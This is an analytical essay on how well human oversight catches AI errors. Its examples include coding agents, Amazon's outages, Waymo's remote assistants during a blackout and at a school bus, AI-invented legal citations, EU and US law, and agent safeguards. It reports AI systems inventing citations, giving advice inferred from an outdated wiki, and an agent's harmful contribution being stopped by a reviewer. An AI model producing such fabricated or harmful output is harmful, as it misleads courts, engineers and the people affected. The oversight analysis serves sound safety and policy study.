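Programmers had ways of containing mistakes long before AI. They usually work on a separate copy of the code, and a version history lets them restore any earlier state. Automatic tests run the changed program and show what no longer works. A colleague then reads the proposed change, called a pull request, before it joins the shared code. An AI agent's mistake reaches customers only if it gets past all these safeguards, and fixing it before then takes little more than redoing the work.

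Tests cover only what somebody thought to test, and if the agent writes both the code and the tests, the same misunderstanding can go into both. Version history restores only code, so it can't recall a sent email or recover an order that a customer abandoned.

Vorwerck (2026), in *Running auto mode in production*, interviewed engineers at three companies that use Claude Code with the automated check instead of approval prompts. Kai Zhou of Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, runs three or four sessions at once. One evening Zhou started an agent at 10 p.m., and by 5 a.m. it had produced three pull requests. Zhou then had three pull requests to review instead of seven hours of separate actions to approve, though each review takes much longer than clicking through a prompt.

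Some engineers at all three companies require human approval for certain actions. Zhou checks the agent's comments on colleagues' code before they go out. Evan Magnussen of Garner Health doesn't let the agent send emails or chat messages without approval. Chad Kunsman of Gusto manually approves each step when the agent works on live infrastructure. Restoring the code doesn't undo any of these actions. Similarly, the only strictly irreversible mistake in OpenAI's test of Operator was an email to the wrong person.

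Anthropic published these interviews to promote its product, and they don't report how many errors reached users. At Gusto, the automated check blocked an action in about 10 per cent of sessions, but some of those blocks may have been mistaken. The interviews are better evidence of where experienced users think human checks are worth their time than of how well those checks work.

A reviewer can also be the last safeguard. In a 2026 incident involving the UK's AI Security Institute, a human reviewer stopped an AI agent's harmful contribution and prevented real harm. The institute believed that the margin of safety had depended on vigilance. However, one case is weak evidence of how often other reviewers would do the same.

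### Amazon's outages and the argument about approval

In early March 2026, Amazon's retail website had four high-severity incidents in a week. One outage lasted six hours and kept shoppers from checking out or seeing prices. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) relays a Financial Times report about a document prepared for an internal meeting on the incidents. The first version of the document named "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a pattern of incidents since the third quarter, but someone deleted the reference before the meeting.

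Amazon disputes that account, saying that only one incident involved AI tools and that none involved code written by AI. In that one incident, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an agent had inferred from an outdated internal wiki.

Accounts also differ on what Amazon did next. Wharton's *Governing AI Agents* (2026) says the company added reviews by senior engineers for AI-assisted changes. Amazon told Fortune that it had not introduced new approval requirements for engineers using AI tools. According to CNBC, senior vice president Dave Treadwell promised staff "controlled friction" for changes to the most critical parts of the site. That could mean more reviews, or it could mean slower releases or more tests.

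In a June interview, Eric Brandwine, a vice president at Amazon Security, argued that human approval is a weak safeguard (summarised in The Next Web's *Amazon says human-in-the-loop AI oversight is failing*). He expects people who repeatedly approve an agent's actions to do a good job at first, then an acceptable one, and "pretty quickly" a poor one. He compares them to emergency room nurses, who respond to every alarm on their first day but to fewer after weeks of false alarms.

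He proposes instead holding the person who deployed an agent responsible for what it does, even if that person didn't approve each step. Every agent at Amazon has its own identity, so the logs record its actions separately from its user's. Fixed rules forbid destructive actions, and each agent has a maximum set of permissions and gets a narrower set for each task.

The laboratory results support Brandwine's point about repetition, since testers who had already answered many prompts blocked the fewest dangerous commands. But he relies on an analogy and his own experience, and gives no figures from Amazon. Holding people responsible afterwards also doesn't recover lost orders. It may make them more careful about which agents they deploy, but blame is of little use to someone who couldn't have foreseen what an agent did. The Next Web reports that IBM calls putting humans in the loop "liability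 laundering", and the same charge would apply to a company that blamed the deployer in such a case.

Wharton recommends that senior staff review AI-assisted changes that affect revenue, legal compliance or customers. Brandwine's argument mostly does not apply to this kind of review, in which a senior engineer might read five important changes a day. The March incident is a bigger problem for the recommendation because, by Amazon's account, an engineer already had the chance to reject the agent's advice before it affected the website, but followed the advice. A second engineer would have helped only if they knew the wiki was out of date or checked whether it was.

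### Driverless taxis that ask for help

Waymo runs taxis without a driver in several American cities. When a car's software is unsure what to do, it can send a question to a person in a remote office. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) explains that the software can use or reject these assistants' answers, and that the assistants don't drive the cars or watch them continuously. In February 2026 about 70 assistants were on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or one for every 43 cars.

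This works as long as few cars need help at the same moment. On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, but sometimes a car asks an assistant to confirm that it can go and waits for the answer. The timetable below combines Waymo's (2026) account to the California Public Utilities Commission with *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), which the agency filed jointly with the city's emergency services.

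| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| About 12:00 | The first traffic lights go dark, and Waymo's cars cope without notable problems |
| 14:20 | Firefighters reach the substation and have to move a Waymo car that is blocking traffic |
| About 17:00 | Requests for confirmation rise far above the usual volume, and answers take longer |
| 17:14 | An ambulance sets out; a stopped Waymo car delays it by 40 minutes |
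| 17:43 | Dispatchers ask Waymo to remove a car that blocks the way to a fire; ten minutes later they are still on hold |
| About 17:55 | Waymo suspends its service |
| 18:00–20:00 | The city receives the largest number of reports about driverless cars |

Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars operated in the affected area for at least part of the time. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more that count as needing outside help under the regulator's definition. The San Francisco County Transportation Authority's *Autonomous vehicle driving in South of Market* (2026) mentions over 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but that is the number of stops, about two per car. Waymo says some of the stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion.

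In more than 96 per cent of the stops, the car eventually drove on by itself. That figure would include a car that blocked a junction for half an hour before leaving, and Waymo has not published how long the stops lasted. In at least 63 cases, someone had to fetch the car.

The telephone line for emergency services became overloaded as well. Dispatchers called it 31 times and spent two hours and 36 minutes on the calls, mostly on hold. One dispatcher stayed on the line for 53 minutes. The city identified 42 incidents with driverless cars that day, compared with six on the previous Saturday, and thinks its staff were too busy to record many others.

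#### Why the queue grew so fast

A team that is large enough on every ordinary day can still fail completely. Suppose a company has 1,000 cars and ten assistants. Each car sends a question at random times, on average once every two hours, and each answer takes 30 seconds. That makes about eight questions a minute, enough work for about four people, so the ten assistants answer nearly all of them immediately.

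In a blackout, each of the 1,000 cars requests help after every five minutes of driving. Ten assistants can answer 20 requests a minute, so each car gets an answer only once every 50 minutes and spends 45 of those minutes stopped.

The queue would disappear only if the company had about 90 assistants or the cars asked for help about a tenth as often. With 20 assistants, each car would still stop for 20 minutes at a time. If the cars asked half as often, each would drive for ten minutes and then stop for 40, because the assistants would still be fully occupied.

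The ten assistants are enough on ordinary days because the cars' difficulties are independent of one another. A power cut gives hundreds of cars the same difficulty at once. The refund agent's clerk could face a similar surge. If the date format in the order database changed overnight and the agent referred every message it couldn't interpret, a clerk who normally gets 20 referrals a day might find 1,000 in the morning.

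The calculation also doesn't account for waiting cars blocking one another, which Stanford CIS, a centre for internet law, points out happened with some robotaxis. Assistants might then have to free the cars in a particular order, which is difficult if each assistant sees only one car and its request for help.

#### What Waymo changed

Fortune (2025) quotes Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety, who attributed the problem to an "operational management failure" rather than the cars' software. On this view, the company should have noticed the overload and acted sooner. Waymo's own timeline offers some support, since almost an hour passed between the surge in requests and the suspension. Suspending the service also didn't clear the streets, because the cars already out still had to return to base or park.

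But the software contributed to the overload. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company introduced the confirmation requests out of caution when its fleet was smaller. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic lights that day, which suggests that many of the requests were unnecessary. Waymo has since added an alert for sudden surges, and staff can now mark an area as blacked out so that cars there send fewer requests. The company is relying more on reducing requests than on adding staff to answer them.

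California responded with new rules, announced in April in the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). Companies must answer calls from emergency services within 30 seconds and, when officials close off an emergency zone, order their cars out within two minutes. The state's Public Utilities Commission asked Waymo in May how it protects passengers during major disruptions, then approved the company's expansion to more of California in August, according to the commission's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026).

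No blackout of that size has yet tested the changes, as far as the public record shows. *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (Campbell, 2026) reports that during a storm in November 2026, several cars couldn't get through flooded streets and caused traffic jams, and Waymo paused its service again. *Waymo issues double safety recall days after California bans robotaxis from freeways* (Sinkewicz, 2026) reports that California also barred the cars from freeways that month, and that Waymo issued two recalls, over closed freeway lanes and places where people direct traffic by hand.

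#### One wrong answer

A remote assistant with enough time to respond can still make things worse. The NTSB's preliminary report *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes an incident in Austin, Texas, on 12 January. A Waymo car correctly stopped for a school bus that had its red lights flashing and its stop arms out. The car then sent a query to an assistant in Michigan about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past while children were boarding. Nobody was hurt. Five other vehicles also passed the bus.

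In Austin, the car had already done the right thing, but it then followed dangerous advice from its human supervisor. *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), from the office of Senator Edward J. Markey, notes that all seven companies it questioned said their cars would ignore such advice. Waymo's cars wait for an answer because a wrong answer to a stopped car is more dangerous than a late one. But stopped cars can also do harm. In San Francisco, one delayed an ambulance and two others got in the way of firefighters.

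### Invented citations in court

Lawyers have repeatedly submitted court filings with citations that an AI system had made up, although these errors should be easy for a human to catch. A filing contains perhaps a few dozen citations, and checking whether a cited case exists takes a few minutes. The lawyer usually has days to do this, can correct every citation before submitting the filing, and takes responsibility for its contents by signing it.

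Damien Charlotin maintains a database of court decisions on AI hallucinations in legal filings (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*). It grew from 149 cases in June 2025 to 690 in mid-December, according to eDiscovery Today's *AI Hallucinations Cases Are Not Slowing Down, They're Speeding Up…A Lot* (2025). Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal software, reports that it listed 2,184 cases by 10 October 2026, including 1,492 in the United States. The database therefore grew by about three cases a day between June and December 2025, and by about five a day after that.

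The count can't show what share of AI-assisted filings contain invented material, because nobody knows how many people used AI to prepare theirs. It covers any party to a case, so not every entry was signed by a professional. It leaves out invented citations that nobody looked up. It would rise if more people used AI, if judges paid closer attention, or if people checked their filings less carefully.

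The problem also affects experienced people and large cases. Bot Mutiny's *England and Wales Courts* (2026) summarises a Bureau of Investigative Journalism search that found at least 25 cases in England and Wales in 2026 with undisclosed AI use or other problems with AI tools. In one, a $21 million dispute between two oil companies, a barrister based an argument on a ruling that an AI system had invented and attributed to a senior judge.

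People still need to check the output of specialised software. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites research by Magesh and colleagues, who found that legal research tools that look up real documents still produced false material 17 to 33 per cent of the time.

Judges have mostly responded with penalties. AFP's *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) describes a lawyer who had to pay $1,000 and take a three-hour course. Law360's *AI Mishap Has Judge Questioning 'Our Collective Character'* reports that a judge in a Massachusetts insurance dispute barred a lawyer from the case and ordered payment of up to $10,000 of the other side's costs. UNC Law Library also mentions that one state changed its court rules to require people to verify that the authorities they cite exist. The count has kept rising despite the penalties, though it might have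 risen faster without them.

A Delaware case shows how a lawyer can sign a document without checking it. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* reports that a judge found that three lawyers had broken professional rules over false citations but sanctioned only two. The third, the local counsel, had received the document at the last minute but accepted responsibility.

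Courts have a second check, because the opposing side has a strong incentive to look up the citations and judges have staff who can do the same. Every case in Charlotin's database is one that somebody caught. This limits the damage, and Charlotin told AFP that some lawyers still win because they were right on the merits. But people who didn't cause the problem have to do the checking. Judge Linda Kevins of New York complained that such mistakes waste the time and money of the other party and the court.

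### Which of the four facts matter most?

| Deployment | Can people see the error? | Can they reverse it? | Time to decide | Cases per person | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mammography | Often only when a cancer appears later | No | As long as the images need | Fewer than before | As good as two readers, with less work |
| Code before release | Often, through tests | Yes | Hours or days | A few finished changes | Apparently good, but without published error counts |
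| Amazon's one AI-related incident | Only by checking the wiki's advice | The fault, yes; lost sales, no | Not public | Not public | The engineer followed the advice |
| Waymo on an ordinary day | The car signals its own doubt | Usually | Short | One assistant for 43 cars | Usually a prompt answer |
| Waymo in the blackout | The car signals its own doubt | The stop, yes; an ambulance's delay, no | Short | Far more requests than assistants could answer | Blocked streets |
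| Waymo at the school bus | Yes, with a correct reading of the scene | Not if the car hits a child | Short | One question | A wrong answer |
| Court filings | Only by looking up the citation | Yes, before filing | Usually days | A few dozen citations | Repeated failures |

The clearest contrast is in how many cases need human help at the busiest moment. Waymo used the same kind of car and the same procedure before and during the blackout, but the results changed when requests came in faster than the assistants could handle them. An average ratio, such as one assistant for every 43 cars, would not have predicted this.

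Reversibility has little effect on whether a person catches an error, but it largely determines how much harm a missed error does. Programmers can let an agent work all night because they can discard the result in the morning, and the same programmers go back to approving each step when they can't undo the agent's work. Human checks can also work when errors are irreversible, as in mammography, but in Sweden a radiologist examines every image, which takes far more work than clicking to approve.

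How much time people had and how visible the problem was are less good at explaining where supervision worked. Lawyers had the most time and still didn't check the AI's output. Waymo's cars signaled when they were uncertain, which made the problem as visible as possible, but this didn't help when nobody was free to respond.

The contrast between the radiologists and the lawyers depends on whether a person can finish the task without checking, which isn't one of the four facts. A radiologist has to look at a mammogram to report on it, but a lawyer can sign a filing without opening the cases it cites. The engineer at Amazon could also follow the agent's advice without checking where it came from. Having time and few cases to review makes a real check possible, but the person may still skip it.

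These conclusions rest on seven rows from five kinds of deployment. The four facts recorded for each row could combine in at least 16 ways, so most combinations don't appear. Only the mammography trial had a control group. The failures are in the table because they made the news or came before a judge, and quiet successes rarely do either. Almost all the table's evidence about simultaneous demand comes from the blackout.

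The companies have better evidence. Waymo must know how its remote assistants' response times change with the number of requests, and its competitors have similar records. Senator Markey asked seven of the companies, including Waymo, how often their remote assistants step in, and all seven refused to say.

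## What does the law let human oversight replace?

Laws on AI rely on people to check a system's output in two ways. Some require a human check in addition to everything else the system's makers must do. Others relax those other requirements if a person makes the final decision. Only the second kind lets a company with an unreliable system use a reviewer in place of a better system.

### An extra duty under the EU AI Act

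The AI Act places its most detailed requirements on high-risk systems. These include AI that keeps certain products safe, such as medical devices, and AI used for sensitive purposes listed in Annex III, such as choosing job applicants or deciding on public benefits. Most duties fall on the provider, which develops the system and puts it on the market. Others fall on the deployer, the organisation that uses it.

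Article 9 requires providers first to eliminate or reduce risks through design as far as is technically feasible, then to control the risks they can't eliminate, and to give deployers information and, where appropriate, training. The remaining risk must be acceptable, both for each hazard and overall. Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout the system's life, with no exception for systems that a person supervises. Article 14 also requires human oversight, "in particular where such risks persist despite the application of other requirements".

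Suppose a company sells a tool that ranks job applicants, and the tool marks people down for gaps in their CVs, which hurts parents who took leave. The company first has to try to remove the effect, perhaps by retraining the model without employment dates, even if recruiters read every CV. If some of the effect remains, the company can have the tool flag applicants who would rank higher without the gap, so that recruiters can review them. It also has to tell employers about the problem.

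The wording leaves some room to substitute human oversight for built-in robustness. The company might argue that retraining isn't feasible and that the recruiters' review makes the remaining risk acceptable. Article 9 requires testing the system against metrics and probabilistic thresholds set in advance, but neither Article 9 nor Article 14 sets the share of errors that reviewers must catch, or limits how much risk reduction a provider may attribute to them. If the tool treats 6 per cent of applicants unfairly and the company assumes that recruiters catch nine in ten cases, it will expect 0.6 per cent of applicants to still be treated unfairly. If recruiters catch 45 per cent of cases, as reviewers with ordinary approval prompts did in Hossain and colleagues' experiment, the figure is 3.3 per cent.

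#### What overseers need

Article 14 requires the provider to supply a system that overseers can override and stop, and whose limits and output they can understand and interpret. Article 26 requires the deployer to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. These rules cover information, authority and skill, three of the conditions described earlier for a useful check. Neither article mentions the time an overseer needs for each case, though "support" arguably includes it.

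The law explicitly requires independent human checks in one situation. When a system identifies people remotely, for example by their faces on camera footage, two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it. But EU or national law can waive this requirement as disproportionate in policing, border control, migration and asylum, where a false match can lead to someone being detained.

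Article 14 also says overseers should be able to "remain aware" of automation bias, but awareness is a weak safeguard. Gaudeul and colleagues warned recruiters and bankers about a biased model, and the warning helped little.

#### How could anyone test compliance?

*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) compares two ways to test compliance. In the first, an auditor uses a checklist to ask whether the overseer has had training, has heard about automation bias and has a stop button. This is cheap, but a company could pass with overseers who catch almost no bad outputs. In the second, researchers run experiments in which overseers monitor the system for a set period, and record whether they notice bad outputs and override them correctly.

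Experiments measure what the law is supposed to achieve, but they need specialists, and their results may not carry over from one workplace to another. It is also unclear how often to repeat them, for instance after a software update or a change of staff. For fairness, researchers may not agree on which outputs are wrong. Langer and colleagues suggest using a checklist first and an experiment when the checklist gives no clear result. For severe failures, I would start with the experiment, because a checklist is most likely to give a clear but misleading result when the paperwork is good. The experiment can be small because, by the earlier calculation, catching 29 realistic planted errors in a row is enough to support a catch rate of 90 per cent.

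Langer and colleagues warn that without testable standards, almost any arrangement could pass as compliant. The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reports that companies asked to document oversight under Article 26 often point to an organisation chart and assume that is enough. A chart identifies who is responsible, but it can't show whether that person has the training or authority to reject an output.

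#### When the duties start

As of December 2026, the high-risk requirements don't yet apply. They were due to start on 2 August 2026 for the uses in Annex III, but an amending law took effect six days earlier and postponed them. The Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the official text, which sets these dates:

| Systems | Original start | New start |
|---|---|---|
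| Uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

Systems on the market before the new dates are exempt from the requirements unless their design later changes significantly. An employer that bought a ranking tool in 2026 could therefore keep using it for years without the oversight that Article 14 requires. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design does not change.

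The Omnibus also softened the duty of providers and deployers, in force since February 2025, to work on their staff's understanding of AI. Under the new wording, they are to support the development of that understanding but need not guarantee any specific level of it.

### When can a system escape the high-risk rules?

Article 6(3) exempts a system with a purpose listed in Annex III from the high-risk category if it poses no significant risk, for example because it doesn't materially influence a decision. A provider can claim the exemption if the system performs a narrow procedural task, improves the result of finished human work, detects departures from earlier decision patterns, or prepares for an assessment that someone else makes. An Annex III system that profiles people, meaning it evaluates personal aspects such as reliability or performance, is always high-risk.

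The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) state that a provider can't obtain the exemption for a system "simply by adding to it a requirement for human involvement", such as a review of its output. The system's purpose determines whether it falls under Annex III, and a person's involvement doesn't change that purpose.

Consider four versions of a tool for university admissions. In each, staff read every application and make the final decision.

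| What the tool does | Likely classification under the draft |
|---|---|
| Sorts applications by the course applied for and marks exact duplicates | Exempt, as a narrow procedural task |
| Scores applicants before staff read their files | High-risk, because it evaluates the applicants |
| Compares finished decisions with past ones and explains the differences to staff, who review those cases | Exempt, if it doesn't profile anyone |
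| Rechecks finished decisions and proposes different outcomes | High-risk, because it goes beyond refining what staff have done |

The amount of human review is similar in all four versions, so it can't explain the different results. The exempt versions qualify because the tool has little influence on who gets a place. In the third, the order of work also matters, because staff form their own judgment before the tool flags anything. The draft requires the later review to be "meaningful and comprehensive", covering the evidence behind the first decision as well as the tool's result.

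A provider also can't split the scoring tool into several modules and call each one preparatory. The Commission would assess linked components together, including AI agents that coordinate their actions, if their combined purpose is high-risk.

A practical weakness of the exemption is that providers assess themselves. They must document their reasoning, register the system and show the documents to authorities on request, but nobody has to approve the exemption beforehand. The guidelines are also a draft and, as the European Commission notes, not binding. Only the Court of Justice of the European Union can settle what Article 6(3) means.

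### A person who nearly always follows the score

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives human involvement more legal weight, because Article 22 restricts decisions based *solely* on automated processing that have legal or similarly serious effects on someone. The law firm TLT lists the exceptions: the decision is necessary for a contract, the person has explicitly consented, or EU or national law allows it. A company may also avoid the restriction by adding a person to the process, which gives it a reason to add someone who does very little.

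The Court of Justice limited this option in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA case. SCHUFA is a German credit agency that calculates how likely people are to repay their debts. A bank refused a loan to a woman with a poor score, and she wanted to know more about how SCHUFA had calculated it. SCHUFA argued that the bank had made the decision. The Court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it.

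According to Verfassungsblog (2023), the Court relied on a German court's finding that a low score led to refusal "in almost all cases". The Court was also concerned about a gap in protection for people subject to automated decisions, who have a right to meaningful information about the logic involved. If only the bank's refusal had counted as a decision, the woman might have been unable to get this information from anyone, since the bank didn't know how the score worked and SCHUFA would have had no duty to explain it.

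Suppose a bank receives 1,000 loan applications from people to whom a credit agency has given low scores, and its loan officers refuse 985. The officers formally make each decision, but under the SCHUFA ruling the agency has probably already made an automated decision about each applicant. At a second bank, officers read payslips and rent records and lend to 350 of 1,000 similar applicants. That bank and the agency can argue much more convincingly that the score was only one factor. The Court set no percentage, so the cases in between are uncertain.

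A bank's refusal rate for low-scoring applicants can't show by itself whether its officers are exercising judgment. If low scores predicted default very well, careful officers would also refuse nearly everyone who had one. And a bank could lower the rate by approving a few applicants at random. European data protection authorities have therefore asked for more than a person's presence. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider all the relevant data. To show that its officers meet this standard, a bank would need records of what they read and why they agreed or disagreed with the score.

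### Clinical software that a doctor can review

American law goes furthest in letting a human check replace scrutiny of the software. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including many programs. In 2016 Congress exempted some software that supports clinical decisions, if it meets four conditions:

1. It doesn't analyse medical images, or signals and patterns from diagnostic or monitoring equipment.
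2. It displays or analyses medical information, such as patient records or treatment guidelines.
3. It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a condition.
4. It lets the professional independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that they need not rely primarily on it.

Suppose a program recommends an antibiotic for a patient with pneumonia and shows the guideline it applied, the patient's allergies and kidney function, and any missing test results. A doctor can follow the reasoning and disagree, so the program can qualify, and its maker then doesn't have to show the FDA that it works. A second program uses a model trained on a million records to choose an antibiotic but gives no usable reasons, so it fails the fourth condition. A third gives clear reasons but also reads the chest X-ray, so it fails the first condition,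 even if the doctor could look at the same X-ray.

Software can also lose the exemption if it supports time-critical decisions. The FDA has treated such software as a device because a doctor in an emergency has little chance to examine the basis of a recommendation. A sepsis alarm would therefore be hard to fit into the exemption.

In its 2022 guidance, the FDA interpreted the third condition as covering only software that offers several options, so a program that gave a single recommendation didn't meet it. The agency's January 2026 revision says it doesn't intend to enforce device rules against such a program if only one option is clinically appropriate and the program meets the other conditions. This makes sense for the pneumonia program, which would otherwise have to list a second-best drug to avoid regulation, but it also removes a small prompt to consider alternatives. The statute itself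 hasn't changed.

The fourth condition requires that doctors be able to review the reasoning, but it doesn't require evidence that they do. In the SCHUFA case, by contrast, the Court looked at how banks actually used the score. Being able to review the reasoning doesn't guarantee a sound review. Some physicians in Chanda and colleagues' study gave up correct answers after seeing the AI's sources.

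### Green's case against requiring oversight

Ben Green, who studies technology and public policy at the University of Michigan, examined 41 policies that call for human oversight of government algorithms. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, he argues that such policies can do harm even when lawmakers mean them as protection. His argument runs roughly as follows:

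1. Governments justify using algorithms in serious decisions, such as sentencing or benefits, by promising that a person will oversee them.
2. The promise protects people only if overseers can tell good outputs from bad ones and override the right ones.
3. Research shows that people can't do this reliably, and that explanations and instructions to use their own judgment don't fix it.
4. The promise therefore makes flawed algorithms look acceptable without making them safer.
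5. When an algorithm causes harm, the overseer is the obvious person to blame, while the agency that chose it and the company that built it avoid responsibility.

Green concludes that agencies should have to justify an algorithm before using it. They would need to show that it suits the decision and that evidence supports the kind of oversight they propose. The public would then get to review and approve the plan.

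*Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence*, by the lawyer Htin, gives examples of the fifth step. In one, from 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona after its software failed to classify her correctly. Uber settled with her family, but prosecutors charged the safety driver, who had been streaming a television show, with negligent homicide. Htin sees the driver as a "liability sponge" who absorbed the blame for a badly designed system. That is only part of the explanation, because the driver also chose to watch the show. But a company that pays someone to watch a self-driving car for hours should expect their attention to lapse and plan for it.

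Social workers can be blamed for ignoring the data if they override a child-welfare algorithm and a child is hurt, or for enforcing the algorithm's bias if they follow it and it discriminates. Following the algorithm is often the defensive choice, because a mistake the software also made is easier to excuse. Blame can therefore make overseers less likely to override wrong outputs, even though they are there to catch those errors.

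#### Does accountability need a person?

One reply is that someone has to answer for a decision, and software can't. If an agency removes the caseworker, an applicant may find only a chain of offices and suppliers, each saying another is responsible. This is a good reason to make a person responsible, but that person needn't be the one who clicks "approve". A manager who chose the algorithm, and could have rejected it, has more control over its errors than a caseworker with 15 seconds per file.

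The AI Act partly follows this approach. It places the duties in Articles 9, 14 and 15 on providers and those in Article 26 on deployers, but none on the individual overseer. An overseer may still face discipline from an employer or liability under other laws.

#### Someone to hear an objection

Green's argument is weaker against contestability, the ability to challenge a decision and have someone reconsider it. Most of the evidence in his third step concerns people who must find an error among many ordinary cases without help. A reviewer who hears an appeal already knows someone disputes the result, and usually gets facts the algorithm lacked, such as those Michigan's accused workers could have supplied.

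Appeals only work for people who learn about the decision and can wait for a new one. They also come after the harm has begun. They are a strong reason to keep human review after a decision, but they don't show that human review before it makes an unreliable algorithm safe to use.

#### Better-designed oversight

Others accept Green's evidence but blame how the job is designed. Htin proposes that a deployer should count as negligent if it assigns a person to oversee an AI without designing the work around human abilities. For example, a judge would enter their own reasoning before seeing a risk score, and the system would prompt them to reconcile any difference. Overseers would practise on cases where the AI fails, and the screen would show when the AI is working outside the conditions it was trained for.

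Some redesigns help, as Hossain and colleagues' more informative screens did, so Green's third step is too pessimistic if it means that people can never oversee AI effectively. But Htin would also treat it as a breach of duty to leave out certain aids, including maps that highlight the data a model relied on. Such explanations have a poor record, so a court that required them would reward companies for buying something that may not work.

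This reply is therefore close to Green's proposal, since both depend on evidence that a particular form of oversight works. His argument is strongest against laws that permit a system's use just because a person is present. It is weaker against Article 14, which requires oversight in addition to the duty to build a robust system, unless providers use that oversight as an excuse to do less under Article 9.

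### Reviewers or robustness: the negligence test

Most shops and many hospitals will never read Article 9, but in the United States and elsewhere they can be liable for negligence if they fail to take reasonable care and someone is hurt. In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand expressed the idea as a formula, in a case about a barge that broke loose from its moorings. A party is negligent if it omits a precaution whose burden *B* is less than the probability of harm *P* times the loss *L*:

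*B* < *P* × *L*

This form assumes that the precaution would have prevented the whole loss. Human checks rarely do, so the comparison should use the loss they prevent. With the catch rate *d* and the share of harm *r* that a catch still prevents, as defined earlier, a reviewer is worth requiring if

*B* < *P* × *L* × *d* × *r*

Suppose an AI system writes medication instructions for 20,000 patients a year as they leave a hospital. One set of instructions in 1,000 contains a harmful error, and each error costs €15,000 on average, so the expected harm is €300,000 a year. Pharmacists could check every set for €120,000 a year and would stop 60 per cent of the errors before patients go home. For €100,000 a year, the hospital could instead buy a more robust version of the system, which handles unusual abbreviations and missing entries and makes 80 per cent fewer errors.

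| Choice | Cost of precautions | Expected harm that remains | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | €0 | €300,000 | €300,000 |
| Pharmacists | €120,000 | €120,000 | €240,000 |
| More robust system | €100,000 | €60,000 | €160,000 |
| Both | €220,000 | €24,000 | €244,000 |

Doing nothing is negligent, because either precaution costs less than the harm it prevents. The more robust system is the better choice because it has the lowest total cost. But if the hospital has already hired the pharmacists, adding the more robust system would prevent €96,000 of harm, 80 per cent of the remaining €120,000, and cost €100,000. A court that looks only at this addition would find no duty to buy it, although replacing the pharmacists' check with the more robust system would save €80,000 a year overall. To avoid this, the court has to compare the complete alternatives rather than only the added precaution.

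The result also depends heavily on the catch rate. The pharmacists' check pays for itself only if they stop more than 40 per cent of the errors, and experiments have measured rates both above and below that. A hospital that hasn't measured its reviewers' catch rate can't know whether paying them is a reasonable precaution.

The calculation changes again for the developer. Suppose making the system more robust costs €1 million a year. A single hospital wouldn't be negligent in refusing to pay that, because it would prevent only €240,000 of harm. But if 50 such hospitals use the system, the same work prevents €12 million of harm. Htin applies the legal scholar Guido Calabresi's principle that liability should rest with whoever can prevent the harm most cheaply, and argues, though without giving figures, that this is usually the developer. Some errors are cheaper to prevent locally, such as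 those caused by one hospital's private abbreviations. But when the fault is in the shared model, repairing it once costs less than paying pharmacists at 50 hospitals to catch the errors.

It can be hard to say what a reasonable precaution would have been. If a hospital uses an AI system because it sees tumours that doctors can't, a doctor can't verify its findings by eye. Htin notes that the burden of precaution is then practically infinite, so the doctor may not be negligent at all. The patient could be left without compensation unless the developer is liable. Htin would therefore presume a developer negligent after an unexplained harm, unless it can show that it followed a recognised risk-management standard. That gives victims a better chance of compensation, but a developer with complete paperwork and a fragile model might still escape liability, just as a deployer might by showing that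 it had assigned oversight roles.

The formula also gives equal weight to a euro the hospital spends and a euro of harm to a patient. In the example, adding the pharmacists to the robust system would reduce expected harm by €36,000 a year but cost €120,000, so the formula does not require them. That may be reasonable on average, but a patient injured by one of the remaining errors gets no compensation under negligence law if the hospital and the developer both took reasonable care.

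## What must be built in when a human check is too weak?

The hospital in the last example could buy a more robust system instead of paying pharmacists to check a fragile one. Owners of AI agents have more options, because much of an agent's danger comes from the tools and permissions around the model. The table lists six measures from strongest to weakest and shows whether each one addresses failures that nobody notices in time, that nobody can undo, or that do severe harm if missed.

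| Measure | In the shop | Problem it treats | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the ability | The agent has no tool that can export the customer file | All three, for that one action | Closing every other route to the same effect |
| Limit permissions | The agent sees one order at a time and can refund at most €50 | Severe | Limits that the agent can't change |
| Make actions reversible | Refunds wait a day, and backups are out of the agent's reach | Irreversible | Someone noticing before the deadline |
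| Stop safely | The agent halts after a run of odd refunds and leaves the rest unpaid | Severe, by ending a series of failures early | A warning sign, and a harmless state to stop in |
| Check automatically | A program compares each refund with the order | Unnoticed | The program recognising the failure |
| Ask a person | A clerk looks at refunds that the program can't match | Unnoticed | Information, time and attention |

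The first two measures work even when nobody is watching. The others depend on someone or something noticing a problem, and having a person approve every action is the least dependable way to notice one.

### Limits, rollbacks and stops

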